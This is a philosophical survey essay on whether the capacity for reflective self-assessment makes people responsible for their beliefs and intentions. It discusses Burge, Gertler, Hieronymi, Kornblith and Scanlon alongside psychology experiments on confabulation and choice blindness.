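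The 1998 paper adds the concept "I". According to Wright, Smith and Macdonald (2000), in *Knowing Our Own Minds*, a person who finds fault with some set of attitudes has no immediate reason to change anything unless she recognises them as her own. Suppose the adult reads an anonymous account of someone who trusted an informant with a hopeless record. She thinks this person's belief is baseless, but does not realise that the account is about her. To see that she should change her mind, she must also think "that's me".

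### Reasoners who cannot review their reasons

Burge allows that creatures incapable of reflective self-assessment can be rational. He thinks that small children and animals reason, but blindly, without appreciating their reasons as reasons. He also distinguishes two ways a belief can be in good standing. A person has a *justification* if she has reasons for the belief. She has an *entitlement* if a reliable, properly working ability, such as sight or memory, produced the belief. She can have an entitlement without understanding it or even having the concept of evidence. Begby describes this as part of Burge's campaign against accounts of knowledge that demand too much intellectual sophistication, and so imply that young children and animals know nothing.

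The dog could therefore be entitled to believe there is food in the left box if it could smell the food. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Burge thinks some animals probably have reasons for their perceptual beliefs, and hence even justifications, though the animals cannot understand them. Forcehimes thinks an attitude can be reasonable or unreasonable only if critical reasoning has the function of producing it, so he excludes unsophisticated animals from such assessment. Burge's account leaves more room for a creature whose beliefs we can assess but who is not responsible for them.

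Burge introduces responsibility only for critical reasoners. The conference paper *Expressivism, Self-Knowledge, and Critical Rationality* attributes to him the view that we are epistemically responsible because we can review our attitudes and reasoning, and confirm or correct them by rational standards. This capacity includes correcting them as well as reviewing them. If the adult could see that her trust in the informant was baseless but could not correct it, she would lack part of what Burge thinks makes her responsible.

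Akeel Bilgrami connects responsibility with self-knowledge even more tightly. As Wright and colleagues describe his position, a person exercising responsible agency has an attitude if and only if she believes that she has it. He denies that this link is merely causal, however reliable, because a causal link could break down and leave a responsible agent wrong about her own attitudes. But we do seem to accept that responsible agents can be wrong in this way. Suppose the adult sincerely denies that she trusts the informant, yet goes to whichever box he points to. We would probably say that she trusts him without realising it, and we might still call her gullible. Bilgrami would have to say that she does not trust him, or that she is not responsible for doing so. Burge's argument avoids this consequence because it requires only that a critical reasoner have special knowledge of some of its attitudes.

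### Is ordinary self-knowledge enough?

Gertler agrees that a critical reasoner must be able to know its own attitudes, but denies that it must know them in a special way. She disputes the fourth step, which says that if a reasoner knew its beliefs as an observer would, the review and the belief would belong to separate points of view. She defends *empiricism* about self-knowledge, the view that we know our attitudes through ordinary evidence or some reliable process.

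She first separates Burge's argument from a similar one by Sydney Shoemaker, who argued that a rational creature with the relevant concepts must be able to know its own mental states, because it must be able to revise its beliefs when they conflict. An empiricist can agree. David Armstrong, for example, thought that we know our own minds because the brain scans itself, and he could say that a creature without a working scanner would not count as rational. Burge therefore has to show that critical reasoning needs a particular kind of self-knowledge.

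Burge's main example is a juror who realises that his evidence against the defendant is very weak but still believes the defendant is guilty. The juror now has to find a way to get rid of the belief. Burge thinks that this is not critical reasoning, and that the juror relates to his own belief as an observer relates to an object.

Gertler compares two jurors who believe that the defendant is guilty and then realise how weak the evidence is. The deliberative juror immediately stops believing it. The detached juror's belief persists, so he repeatedly imagines the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime, as the defendant claims to have been, until the belief fades. Gertler points out that both jurors may have learned what they believed in exactly the same way, perhaps by picturing the defendant, noticing that he seemed guilty, and inferring that they believed he was. They differ only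 in what happens after they see that the evidence is weak.

Gertler finds the same difference in bodily action. Sebastian Gallegos, a US Marine who lost an arm in Afghanistan, had to learn to use a robotic one. To bend its elbow, he had to think about contracting a biceps he no longer had. Before his injury, if an officer came in and he had a reason to salute, he would simply have saluted. While learning to use the new arm, he had to work out how to raise it. Gertler says that someone occupies the *agential position* on doing something, relative to certain reasons, if she can do it directly on the basis of those reasons. Gallegos lost this position and could regain it with practice. Only the deliberative juror occupies it with respect to giving up her belief.

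Gertler defines critical self-reflection as keeping or revising one's attitudes directly on the basis of *appropriate* reasons, such as evidence. To show why the reasons must be appropriate, Gertler imagines someone who trains herself to accept comforting thoughts and reject upsetting ones effortlessly. Her feelings now affect her beliefs directly, but she is not reasoning critically, because comfort is the wrong kind of reason for a belief. On Gertler's definition, an agent can reflect critically on attitudes it knows about only empirically.

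Sorgiovanni replies that Gertler has explained why the deliberative juror's belief changes immediately, but not why her judgement must give her a reason to change it. If she knows her beliefs only by observation, she might be wrong about them without being careless. It might then be reasonable, given what she actually believes, to keep thinking that the defendant is guilty. Sorgiovanni thinks that Burge needs a kind of self-knowledge in which a reasonable judgement about one's own beliefs cannot be false. He explains how this is possible by drawing on Matthew Boyle's view that believing something and knowing that one believes it are normally two aspects of a single state. If so, one could not have the knowledge without the belief.

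This may secure the adult's knowledge of what she believes, but to judge whether her belief is well supported, she must also know why she holds it. Suppose she thinks the pointing is her only ground for believing that the food is on the left, but the smell of the food has also influenced her without her noticing. After careful thought, she judges the belief baseless, and she is wrong. Her judgment still seems to give her a reason to reconsider, since it would be odd to keep a belief she considers baseless. If so, a judgment can matter even if it isn't guaranteed to be right, and Sorgiovanni requires too much.

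The reflective view does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. If Gertler is right, agents can assess themselves using ordinary self-knowledge, and the reflective view might apply to more creatures than Burge thinks. But her account also shifts attention from self-knowledge to the effect of reasons on beliefs. She suggests in a note that the detached juror may deserve as much credit as the deliberative one, because he works hard to overcome a stubborn belief. We could also fairly ask him why he still believes the defendant is guilty.

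Peacocke's objection is more damaging to the reflective view, because he doubts that critical reasoning requires knowledge of one's particular attitudes. He describes a man who comes home, sees that the car is not in the driveway, and infers that his spouse is still out. The man then remembers her saying that the brakes were faulty. The car may be at the garage, so its absence is poor evidence that she is out, and he drops his conclusion. He has assessed a reason as a reason and changed his mind, but he has thought only about the car, the brakes and his spouse. Quassim Cassam concludes in "Self-Knowledge for Philosophers", a chapter of *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014), that Peacocke has shown Burge to be wrong.

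Burge could reply that this person is not yet a critical reasoner in the full sense, because he has not considered whether he concluded too hastily. But the case still matters for responsibility, because we could ask him why he thought his spouse was out, and he could tell us about the car. We could also criticise him if he had ignored the brakes. He does not seem to need any further ability to assess his own beliefs to understand the question or use the criticism.

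### Action without the same control over belief

Burge and Korsgaard treat belief and action alike. Owens (2011) disagrees in *Deliberation and the First Person*. He accepts that we have *reflective control* over our actions, meaning that we can govern them by judging whether our reasons for them are good enough, and that this control requires self-consciousness. But he denies that anything similar is true of belief. He sides with Bernard Williams, who held that only practical reasoning needs the concept "I".

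*Expressivism, Self-Knowledge, and Critical Rationality* sets out two of Owens's objections to reflective control over belief. One is that judgements about one's reasons are an "idle wheel", because they seem to make no difference to what one believes. To judge that her evidence supports a belief, a person must already be aware of the evidence. If the evidence moves her to believe, she does not need the judgement as well. If it does not, it is unclear why the thought that it *ought* to move her would help.

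The other objection concerns how much evidence is enough. Owens thinks this depends partly on matters other than evidence, such as how important the question is and how much time there is to consider it. These matters properly affect when a person makes up her mind, but she cannot get herself to believe something by reflecting on them. Suppose the adult will lose the food unless she opens a box in the next ten seconds. This is an excellent reason to open one of the boxes, and she can act on it, but she cannot come to believe that the food is on the left because time is running out. So she can use every relevant consideration when she reflects on whether to act, but not when she reflects on whether to believe.

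The "idle wheel" objection is strongest when a person is already responding well to her evidence. If the adult has been swayed by the informant's confidence, a review might remind her of his record. Owens could say that the record then changes her mind and the review only drew her attention to it. Even if so, this does not refute Burge's second step, which is about what she has reason to do, not what changes her mind. Sorgiovanni points out that if someone reasonably concludes that a belief is unreasonable and keeps it anyway without being able to say why, we criticise her for that alone. Her verdict seems to affect how we may judge her, even if it does not change what she believes.

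The conference paper also uses the regress of self-assessment to argue against reflective control. If a person's beliefs are rational only because her judgements about them regulate them, those judgements need supervision too. If the judgements can be rational without supervision, so can the beliefs. This is a good objection to the view that all rationality comes from self-assessment. But Burge allows that small children and animals can have warranted beliefs without reviewing them, so he can accept that supervision must stop somewhere. A defender of the reflective view can also say that self-assessment makes us responsible for our beliefs without being what makes them rational.

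Owens's position raises a problem for any such defender who wants a single account of responsibility for belief and action. In *Normativity and Control*, he argues that belief, intention and action each require a different kind of control, and that our responsibility for each differs accordingly. If he is right, the ability to step back from an impulse could explain why the adult is responsible for opening the left box without explaining why she is responsible for believing that the food is in it.

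### Could "we" replace "I"?

Even if critical reasoning requires a way of marking which attitudes a verdict applies to, the concept "I" may not be the only one that can mark them. In *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, Roelofs imagines a future couple, Alfie and Bettie, who decide to become "hyper-married". They connect their brains with implants and learn to think only in terms of "we". Each regards their two bodies much as most people regard their two arms.

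According to Roelofs, Burge gives two reasons why a person cannot apply her verdicts directly to someone else's beliefs. The other person may have different evidence, and she would need some means of changing his mind. Neither reason would apply to Alfie and Bettie if their implants worked well enough. Each would automatically be aware of the gist of the other's evidence, and could change the other's beliefs without speaking or gesturing, as directly as most of us change our own minds. Roelofs specifies that this must still work like persuasion, so that a new belief lasts only as long as its recipient finds it well supported.

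Suppose Bettie thinks, "We don't need bread." Alfie knows that they do, and her thought immediately gives way to "Actually, we do need bread." Alfie is near the shop, so his body goes in and buys some. Neither has to work out who made the mistake or who corrected it. They use the concept "we" to mark the beliefs that their verdicts apply to directly, just as everyone else uses "I".

One could object that Alfie and Bettie have become a single agent with two bodies, so that their "we" now means "I". Carol Rovane's work supports this objection, because she counts agents by the points of view they reason from, and Alfie and Bettie seem to share one. Roelofs agrees that the couple forms a group agent, but argues that Alfie and Bettie remain agents too. When Bettie thinks "we", the same thought belongs both to her and to the couple. In her thought, "we" refers to a group that includes her, while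 in the couple's thought it refers to the couple itself and so works like "I".

If Roelofs is right, the last step of Burge's argument is too strong, but the step before it still holds. Alfie and Bettie still need to distinguish the beliefs their verdicts directly apply to from other people's beliefs. Answerability is similar. If someone asks Alfie why he is doing something, he may not know whether he or Bettie is doing it, but he can still say, "Whichever of us is doing it, we're doing it for this reason." This answers the question even though he has not identified the action as his own. If the reason was a bad one, it would be harder to decide whom to criticise. Rovane could say that there is only one candidate, while Roelofs would have to choose between Alfie, Bettie and the couple, or allow that more than one of them is responsible.

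### Necessary, sufficient or neither?

As it stands, Burge's argument establishes neither that self-assessment is necessary for rational responsibility nor that it is sufficient. He begins with critical reasoners who already have certain obligations and asks what they must know to meet them. This does not show that other reasoners have no obligations. In a passage that Gertler quotes, Burge says that without an entitlement to judgements about her own attitudes, a person could not be subject to norms about how to change them *given that she had reflected on them*. This is plausible, but such norms could hardly apply to a creature that never reflects. Someone can, however, violate the requirement to believe in line with the evidence without having reviewed anything. For example, a four-year-old who trusts the informant despite his record may have ignored that evidence without ignoring any judgement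 of her own.

To get from Burge's argument to the necessity claim, a defender of the reflective view needs the further premise that it is fair to criticise someone for a belief only if she can review that belief herself. The best support for this premise is that criticising someone involves demanding reasons from her as well as describing what has gone wrong, and it seems unfair to demand reasons from a creature that cannot recognise any. When someone tells the adult that the informant is unreliable, she can see that this counts against her belief and change her mind for that reason. A dog might learn to ignore the pointing if we stopped rewarding it for going to the left box, but we would be training it rather than giving it a reason it could recognise.

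This is a strong argument for requiring *some* grasp of reasons as reasons. But Peacocke's example suggests that someone can have this grasp without assessing her own beliefs. A child who understands "He's often wrong, so his pointing doesn't tell you where the food is" can use the criticism even if she never thinks about her belief as a belief. To show that she also needs reflective self-assessment, the defender would have to find something in the demand for reasons that she cannot understand or act on without it, which Burge does not do.

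Self-assessment is not sufficient for responsibility if it means only the ability to judge one's own attitudes. An adult whose judgments never affected her beliefs would be like a patient reading her own medical records, and it would be odd to hold her responsible for what she found. Burge avoids this problem by requiring that a critical reasoner also be able to correct its attitudes, but then the ability to assess them is only part of what makes it responsible.

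Even that fuller capacity would not make someone responsible for every attitude she has. Gertler notes that philosophers on Burge's side of the debate accept that some beliefs and intentions do not respond to reasons, and that people may know about these only by observing themselves. An adult might easily review and correct most of her beliefs but have one delusion of the kind McHugh describes. She has the general capacity Burge requires, but it does not follow that she is responsible for the delusion.

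## Does reflection give us the control that responsibility requires?

Korsgaard and Burge both think that reflection lets people do more than observe their own minds. If it gives us control over our beliefs and intentions, that could explain why we are responsible for them when a dog is not responsible for its own. But it is hard to say how reflection could give us this control.

### Acting on oneself

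Suppose Ruth suspects a new colleague, Daniel, of stealing from the office cash box. She notices that her only reason is his accent, decides that the suspicion is unfair, and tries to get rid of it. She has lunch with him, avoids a colleague who gossips about him, and reminds herself of the days when the cash was correct. After a month, she no longer suspects him.

Ruth has dealt with her suspicion much as she might a squeaking door. Hieronymi thinks the reflective view is modeled on this kind of activity. When we act intentionally, we have in mind what we mean to do (she calls this *awareness*), and we can do it for any reason we think good enough, such as winning a bet (*discretion*). Reflection seems to give us the same awareness of our own minds and the same discretion over them.

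She objects that Ruth's month of effort consists of more actions. If Ruth is responsible for the suspicion because she can act on it, we still need to know why she is responsible for having the lunches and avoiding the gossip. A defender could say that Ruth might have reflected on those actions too, and changed them. But changing them would take further actions, which raise the same question. Even if Ruth could have reflected again at every stage, we still wouldn't know why that ability makes her responsible for anything.

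The model does fit an owner's responsibility for her dog's misbehaviour, but only because she is already responsible for what she does or fails to do about the dog.

Ruth's verdict raises a similar problem. She might have judged her suspicion unfair only because she was afraid of seeming prejudiced. If she can be responsible for that verdict without first having managed it, it is unclear why she must be able to manage her suspicion to be responsible for it.

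This is a good argument against explaining all responsibility as a kind of self-management. It doesn't refute the necessity claim, since it could still be true that every responsible agent can reflect. But the reflective view also includes the claim that agents are responsible *because* they can reflect, and the argument removes the most natural explanation for that claim.

### Changing one's mind directly

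Defenders can reply that Ruth is an unusual case. Most people who see that they have no evidence for a suspicion stop suspecting, as Gertler's deliberative juror did, without doing anything more to bring their belief into line with their verdict. If endorsing or rejecting a belief is not a further action, the regress never starts.

Hieronymi grants that there may be a special reflective activity of this kind, but she asks why it should be what makes us responsible. Reflection seemed to give us control because it resembled intentional action, and the defender no longer claims that it does. And if Ruth can be responsible for dropping a suspicion as a direct response to her evidence, she might equally be responsible for forming one as a direct response to Daniel's accent. Hieronymi herself thinks we are responsible for a belief or intention because we have settled a question in forming it.

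She also thinks we are wrong to want discretion here. Suppose Ruth could believe that Daniel was honest because someone had offered her £100 to do so. Her belief would then show what she thought was worth doing for £100, but not what she thought of Daniel. We hold people responsible for their beliefs partly because beliefs reveal how they see things, which beliefs would not do if people could adopt them for any reason they liked.

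A defender could still say that reflection corrects mistakes that would otherwise persist. Ruth might never have dropped her suspicion if she hadn't asked what evidence she had for it. This is a good reason to value reflection, but people seem to be responsible even for suspicions they have never examined. To explain this, the defender has to appeal to what those people *could* have done.

### The capacity to have done better

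On this version of the reflective view, Ruth is responsible for an unexamined suspicion because she was able to examine it. Hieronymi tests this idea by imagining that she is impatient with people less gifted than she is, and treats their inability as obstinacy even though she knows better. She could catch herself, but one day she fails to. She thinks she would then be guilty of impatience, and also of negligence for failing to manage it. The charge of negligence makes sense only if she could have managed her impatience, but she sees no reason why the charge of impatience should depend on this.

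One possible reason is that it seems unfair to burden people with blame they had no chance to avoid. Hieronymi answers that resentment is a reaction, not a penalty, and compares it to distrust. If someone is unreliable through no fault of her own and cannot change, that may be tragic, but others do not treat her unfairly by distrusting her. The comparison shows that an unwelcome reaction can be appropriate even if its target could not have avoided it. It does less to show that the target is responsible, because we also distrust things that cannot be responsible, such as rotten ladders.

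Another possible reason is that demands apply only to people who can meet them. Hieronymi thinks few demands work this way. A self-absorbed father who cannot change is still a bad father. Teachers do adjust their demands to each pupil's ability, but she compares moral demands to a hymn written for an ordinary congregation. Nobody rewrites the hymn for the few who sing badly, though people who cannot sing at all are not expected to sing it.

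Her replies concern moral demands, but demands for evidence seem similar. Suppose Ruth grew up among people who all believed foreigners were thieves, so she could not have been expected to question the idea on her own. Her suspicion of Daniel is still groundless, and we can still ask her what it is based on. It would be different if no evidence could change her mind, as with the paranoid delusion McHugh describes. So rational responsibility may require an ability to respond to evidence when someone presents it, even if it doesn't require an ability to manage one's own mind.

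A defender could instead give up the idea of control and say that reflection matters because we need it to understand questions about our reasons. But as Hieronymi points out, understanding them requires only the ability to think about our attitudes, not to change them.

Hieronymi offers a similar explanation of why the creatures we hold morally responsible are also the ones that can reflect. To show someone respect or disrespect, a creature must be able to recognise that the other has a right to expect something of it. This requires thinking about another mind, and a creature that can do that can presumably think about its own mind too. On this account, the reason we don't resent a selfish cat is that it cannot recognise our claims on it, whether or not it can control itself. Hieronymi calls these thoughts preliminary. They concern moral relationships, so they don't show that we can ask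 for someone's evidence only if that person can recognise other people's claims.

### Scrutiny and control

*¿Pueden los animales ser morales?* (Rowlands, 2012) summarises a book on animal morality in which Mark Rowlands attacks the link between reflection and control. He imagines a man called Smith whose motives are entirely hidden from him. Smith steps back when a bus speeds towards him, but has no idea what moved him. He seems to have no control over his motives. If he can neither resist them nor give in to them, it makes no sense to say that he *ought* to resist them. Many philosophers have concluded that an agent's motives can be moral only if the agent can examine and so control them.

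Rowlands accepts that being able to examine one's motives is different from merely having them, but denies that it brings control. *Animal Morality* (Schrynemakers, 2022) describes Rowlands's comparison of two characters. Myshkin acts on kind feelings but cannot reflect on them, and they control him. Marlow can check his motives against moral principles, which seems to give him control. But Marlow's verdicts on his motives may depend on things he does not notice, such as his surroundings. If so, his verdicts control him just as Myshkin's feelings control Myshkin. Examining those verdicts would only produce more verdicts, which might control him in the same way. Rowlands calls the belief that a higher level of thought supplies the missing control the "miracle of the meta".

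Schrynemakers agrees that scrutiny is not enough for control, but points out that it might still be necessary for the control that responsibility requires. She adds that the comparison also causes trouble for Rowlands, who thinks that people are responsible because they understand themselves and morality. If Marlow cannot help reaching his verdicts, it is unclear how understanding could make him responsible for them. She proposes that agents have a basic power to choose without anything making them choose as they do. Animals may use this power unconsciously, while people can use it on motives they have examined. Her proposal gives Marlow control, but only by assuming that such a power exists.

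A simpler reply to Rowlands is that Marlow doesn't need to control his scrutiny for it to help him control his actions. A driver controls her car partly by looking at the road, even though she doesn't control what she sees, and she would steer worse if she did. Marlow's scrutiny could work in the same way, as long as it reliably picks out his bad motives and he then resists them.

This reply preserves the idea that reflection can contribute to control. By the same reasoning, though, Myshkin seems to have some control over what he does without examining anything, if his sympathy reliably responds to suffering and leads him to help. Marlow may have more control, because he can also correct his sympathy when it misleads him.

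### A second check on belief

The epistemologist Hilary Kornblith makes a similar argument about belief in *On Reflection* (2012). He returns to it in the article *Don't Think Twice, It's Alright* (2019), which begins with an example from Laurence BonJour. Norman is a reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is. He finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified because Norman has a duty to reflect critically on his beliefs and has not done so.

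Kornblith replies that he could watch the President's motorcade go down Fifth Avenue, reflect on his evidence and judge it excellent, and still not satisfy BonJour, because he has not yet reflected on that judgement. He makes the same objection to Frankfurt. If my desire for chocolate cake is merely a force acting on me until I want to act on it, then that second desire is also merely a force until I endorse it.

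As with the earlier regress of self-assessment, defenders can avoid this one by requiring only the capacity for reflection.

A check also need not be another belief. Shea suggests that thinkers can monitor their inferences in a way that is more than simply making them but less than intellectual reflection. For example, someone might have a feeling that a step in her reasoning doesn't follow. Such a feeling could stop the regress, but it is not a judgement about how well supported a belief is, so a defender of the reflective view who relied on it would be requiring less than reflective self-assessment.

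Kornblith's second objection is that reflection may be no more reliable than the thinking it is meant to check. An unreliable check can still help, so this objection is not decisive by itself. Suppose that 80 of a person's 100 beliefs are true, and that on reflection she keeps 80 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. She is left with 64 true beliefs and 4 false ones, so 94 per cent of her remaining beliefs are true, although she has lost 16 true ones. But if she keeps 95 per cent of both the true and the false ones, she is left with 76 true beliefs and 19 false ones. The proportion of true beliefs is still 80 per cent, and she may feel surer of all the beliefs she has kept.

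Kornblith thinks reflection is often like the second case. When people review a belief, evidence that supports it comes to mind more easily than evidence against it, so they tend to become more confident without becoming more accurate, and may even become less accurate. In "Thinking Too Much" (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first had to list their reasons for liking or disliking each jam.

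Reflection does help with some other tasks. Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, discusses a problem about Linda, whose description makes her sound like a typical feminist. Many people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Researchers found that a twenty-minute lesson on the relevant rules of logic or probability did not improve people's answers to problems like this, but teaching them to resist the first answer that came to mind improved their answers greatly. People apparently already knew the rules and only needed to stop and apply them.

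Nagel thinks reflection is most useful when other people can inspect our reasoning. She grants that we are unlikely to find our own mistakes by collecting arguments for what we already believe. Kornblith is therefore right that reflection does not guarantee reliability. But some kinds of reflection do correct mistakes, so his objection works only against the view that reflection generally improves our beliefs.

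### Experiments on misjudged reasons

A person who wants to know whether her belief is well supported usually has to know what it is based on. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are often wrong about this. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was of the best quality. The pairs were identical. From left to right, 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the shoppers chose them. When the experimenters asked why, shoppers mentioned things like the knit or the sheerness. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked whether it could have made a difference, almost everyone denied it.

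Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people work out what would plausibly have caused their judgements, rather than observing the causes. Psychologists call it *confabulation* when someone sincerely gives a made-up explanation in this way.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more dramatic example in "Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task" (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each person made fifteen choices, and after some of them the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three cases he used a card trick to hand over the *other* photograph. Participants detected at most 26 per cent of these switches, even counting people who said only afterwards that they had suspected something. In the other cases, they explained a choice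 they had not made. One man said that he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none. Independent raters found these explanations as specific, emotional and confident as those of real choices.

The researchers call this *choice blindness*, and have found it in other settings. In "Magic at the Marketplace" (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues had 180 supermarket customers choose between pairs of jams and pairs of teas, then secretly switched the samples. Customers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. In "Lifting the Veil of Morality" (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg reversed two of the answers that 160 people had given to a survey on moral questions. When the participants read their answers back, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed answer, and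 many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

Kornblith overstates these results in saying that only a very small percentage of people notice the switch. But most of the switches went undetected, which is enough to show that people can confidently explain a choice without remembering how they made it, or even what it was.

### What the experiments do not show

Ben Newell and David Shanks offer another interpretation of the stockings study in "Unconscious Influences on Decision Making" (2014). They point out that the shoppers may have gone along the row from left to right, preferring each new pair if it seemed no worse than the best so far. In that case, their choices depended on comparing the stockings, and position mattered only because it set the order of comparison. The shoppers could then have been right to deny that they chose a pair because it was on the right. Even so,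 the knit and sheerness could not have made one pair better than the others.

Choice blindness may also have more to do with memory than with self-knowledge. Someone who has forgotten which face he chose will naturally try to explain the choice he thinks he made. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in "A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?" (2013), but had an interviewer guide people through a careful description of how they had made some of their choices. They detected 80 per cent of the switches. The study suggests that people can do much better with help, though someone can notice that a face is the wrong one without knowing why he preferred the other. Made-up explanations sound just like explanations of real choices, but it doesn't follow that the latter are made up too.

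Defenders of reflection could add that when we reflect, we often make up our minds instead of describing what we already think. Ruth may be wrong about why she first suspected Daniel, but if she now asks whether she *should* suspect him, her answer may settle what she believes from now on and why. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found some support for this in "Choice Blindness and Preference Change" (2014). People who had accepted a switched photograph were more likely to choose that face when they saw the same pair again. Their explanations may have helped to create the new preference. But this is not an encouraging example of control, since the experimenter had decided which preference they would form.

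The results bear most directly on Malmgren's view, which requires a responsible person to be able to tell, with moderate reliability, what she believes and for what reasons. Kornblith allows that our explanations of our own beliefs are often quite accurate, because we assume that we had sensible reasons and often we did. They are least accurate when we had no sensible reasons. Most people probably meet Malmgren's requirement, so she can keep it. But someone whose belief has a foolish cause may give a sensible-sounding reason for it, and so miss the mistake that reflection was supposed to reveal.

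Kornblith goes further and thinks that we change our minds in a way nothing like what we seem to do when we deliberate. We seem to assess arguments in light of what we already believe. But if the mind really worked like this, he argues, it would have to take account of everything we believe, including whether it is all consistent. Each additional belief can double the number of combinations to check, so testing even a few hundred beliefs could take until the end of the universe. This shows that nobody checks all her beliefs at once, but not that Ruth cannot check whether an accent is evidence of theft, which involves only a few beliefs. Nagel also points out that someone who has just worked through a problem step by step can often remember the steps that led to the answer.

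In *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), the philosopher John Doris uses such experiments to argue that responsibility cannot depend on accurate reflection. If it did, he thinks, we could hardly ever be confident that anyone was responsible, because something a person would not accept as a reason might always have influenced what she did. He bases responsibility on conversation with others instead.

Vargas (2018), in *Reflectivism, Skepticism, and Values*, replies that an action or judgement usually has many causes. A voter may lean slightly towards the first name on the ballot and still choose a candidate mainly for her policies. To show that the voter was not responding to reasons, we would have to show that nothing he would accept as a good enough reason had influenced him. It therefore matters how often people act or judge without the influence of any such reason, and we cannot learn this from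 experiments designed to mislead them.

Vargas also suggests that many philosophers who praise reflection are best understood as describing an ideal. Complete acceptance of another person may be an ideal of romantic love, but couples who fall short of it still love each other. Likewise, accurate self-assessment may be the best form of agency even if most people are responsible without achieving it. On this reading, the experiments don't undermine the value of reflection, but an ideal that most adults fail to reach cannot be what separates them from dogs. Vargas thinks that defenders of the ideal could accept a fairly low threshold of responsiveness to reasons in everyday life, and a person might reach that threshold without assessing her reasons at all.

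## Are we responsible for attitudes simply because they answer to our reasons?

We can ask what Ruth's suspicion of Daniel is based on, but not what her headache is based on, even if the suspicion is just as unwelcome and hard to get rid of. Several philosophers think this difference explains why people are responsible for their attitudes. On their view, Ruth is responsible for her suspicion because suspicions ought to rest on reasons, whether or not she examined this one or could have managed it better.

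T. M. Scanlon gave the idea its best-known form in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He calls an attitude *judgement-sensitive* if an ideally rational person would have it whenever she judged that there was enough reason for it, and would lose it if she judged that there was not. Belief, intention, fear and admiration are judgement-sensitive, but hunger is not, because even an ideally rational person might feel hungry after concluding that she had eaten enough. Real people's attitudes don't always follow their judgements. Ruth's suspicion may have arisen as soon as Daniel spoke, and it may persist after she judges it baseless, but it is still an attitude that ought to change with that judgement.

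Angela Smith developed Scanlon's idea into what she calls the rational relations view, and kept to it after Scanlon began to put less weight on judgement-sensitivity. In "Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability" (2012), she explains that we are responsible for whatever reflects our evaluative judgements, meaning our views about what matters and what counts as a reason for what. This includes many things we don't choose, such as forgetting a close friend's birthday, an example she discusses in "Responsibility for Attitudes" (2005). The friend may be hurt because forgetting suggests that the friendship matters less than it should. By contrast, "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, since a person's height does not reflect her judgement about anything.

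These judgements need not be conscious. Smith describes someone with sincere egalitarian views who still treats a person's race as a reason for distrust. She thinks we can challenge the distrust as well as the egalitarian views. The same would be true of Ruth, who might be shocked to learn that she treats an accent as evidence of theft.

### Settling a question

Scanlon and Smith identify which attitudes are open to a demand for reasons, and Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, tries to explain why those attitudes are. She starts from a remark in G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). If someone is doing something intentionally, we can ask her why, and "no particular reason" is an acceptable answer, just as "none" is an acceptable answer to "How much money is in your pocket?" But someone who has no pockets will reject the question about money, because it rests on a false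 assumption. Similarly, someone can reject the question "Why are you standing on the hose?" by saying that she did not know she was.

Hieronymi suggests that when we ask someone "Why?", we assume she has settled the question of whether to do what she is doing. We can't be assuming that she has a reason, because then "no particular reason" would reject the question instead of answering it. Beliefs settle questions too. If Ruth believes that Daniel took the money, she has settled for herself whether he did, even if she never asked herself the question or thought it over. Because she has the belief, she has an answer, and others can ask what she thinks supports it.

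This also explains why making oneself believe something is different from believing it. Someone who wants to believe that the lights are off can get up and switch them off. If we ask why she flicked the switch, she might say that she wanted to be sure of a dark room. That doesn't answer the question of why she believes the lights are off, for which she has to give evidence that they are off. She is answerable for both the action and the belief, but each needs its own kind of reason.

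*Mental Agency and Attributionist (or "Real Self") Accounts of Moral Responsibility* (Schmitt 2011) sets out Hieronymi's terms for two kinds of control over our attitudes. We have *managerial control* when we act on our attitudes as we might act on furniture, to get them into the state we want. We have *evaluative control* when our attitudes change because our view of the world changes. Ruth used managerial control when she had lunch with Daniel to stop suspecting him. If her suspicion had vanished because she discovered that the cash was never missing, she would have exercised evaluative control. She would have been thinking about the cash, not about her own mind, so evaluative control does not depend on the reflective distance that Hieronymi criticises elsewhere.

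People can manage each other's attitudes as well as their own. In Gertler's *Agency and self-knowledge*, Nigella wants to cook aubergine parmigiana but hates shopping, so she persuades her brother Nigel to cook it, knowing that he will then buy the ingredients. She plans to take over the cooking, because he is terrible at it. Nigella can justify getting Nigel to intend to cook, but she cannot justify his intention itself, since she thinks he has no good reason to cook. Only Nigel can answer for it, by saying why he should make dinner.

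Evaluative control may not seem like control at all. Schmitt points out that philosophers such as Smith and Hieronymi need responsibility to involve some kind of control, because they do not want to hold people responsible for attitudes that an evil demon has put into their heads. But she thinks there is nothing between choosing an attitude and being passive towards it, so these philosophers must either reintroduce choice or hold people responsible for things that merely happen to them. She thinks they have missed this because they treat reasoning about what is true as if it were just like reasoning about what to do.

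Deciding what to do does differ from forming a belief. When Ruth wonders whether to have lunch with Daniel, she may have good reasons on both sides and be free to go either way. When she counts the cash and finds it all there, she doesn't have that freedom about what to believe. But she isn't necessarily passive. Someone adding up a restaurant bill cannot choose the total, yet if she gets it wrong, the mistake is hers. The demon is a harder case. If it implanted in Ruth the belief that Daniel was a thief, it would be unfair to criticise her for acquiring it. But if she then counted the cash, found it all there and still believed he had stolen some, we could fairly ask her why. Her responsibility seems to depend less on how she got the belief than on how she responds to evidence now.

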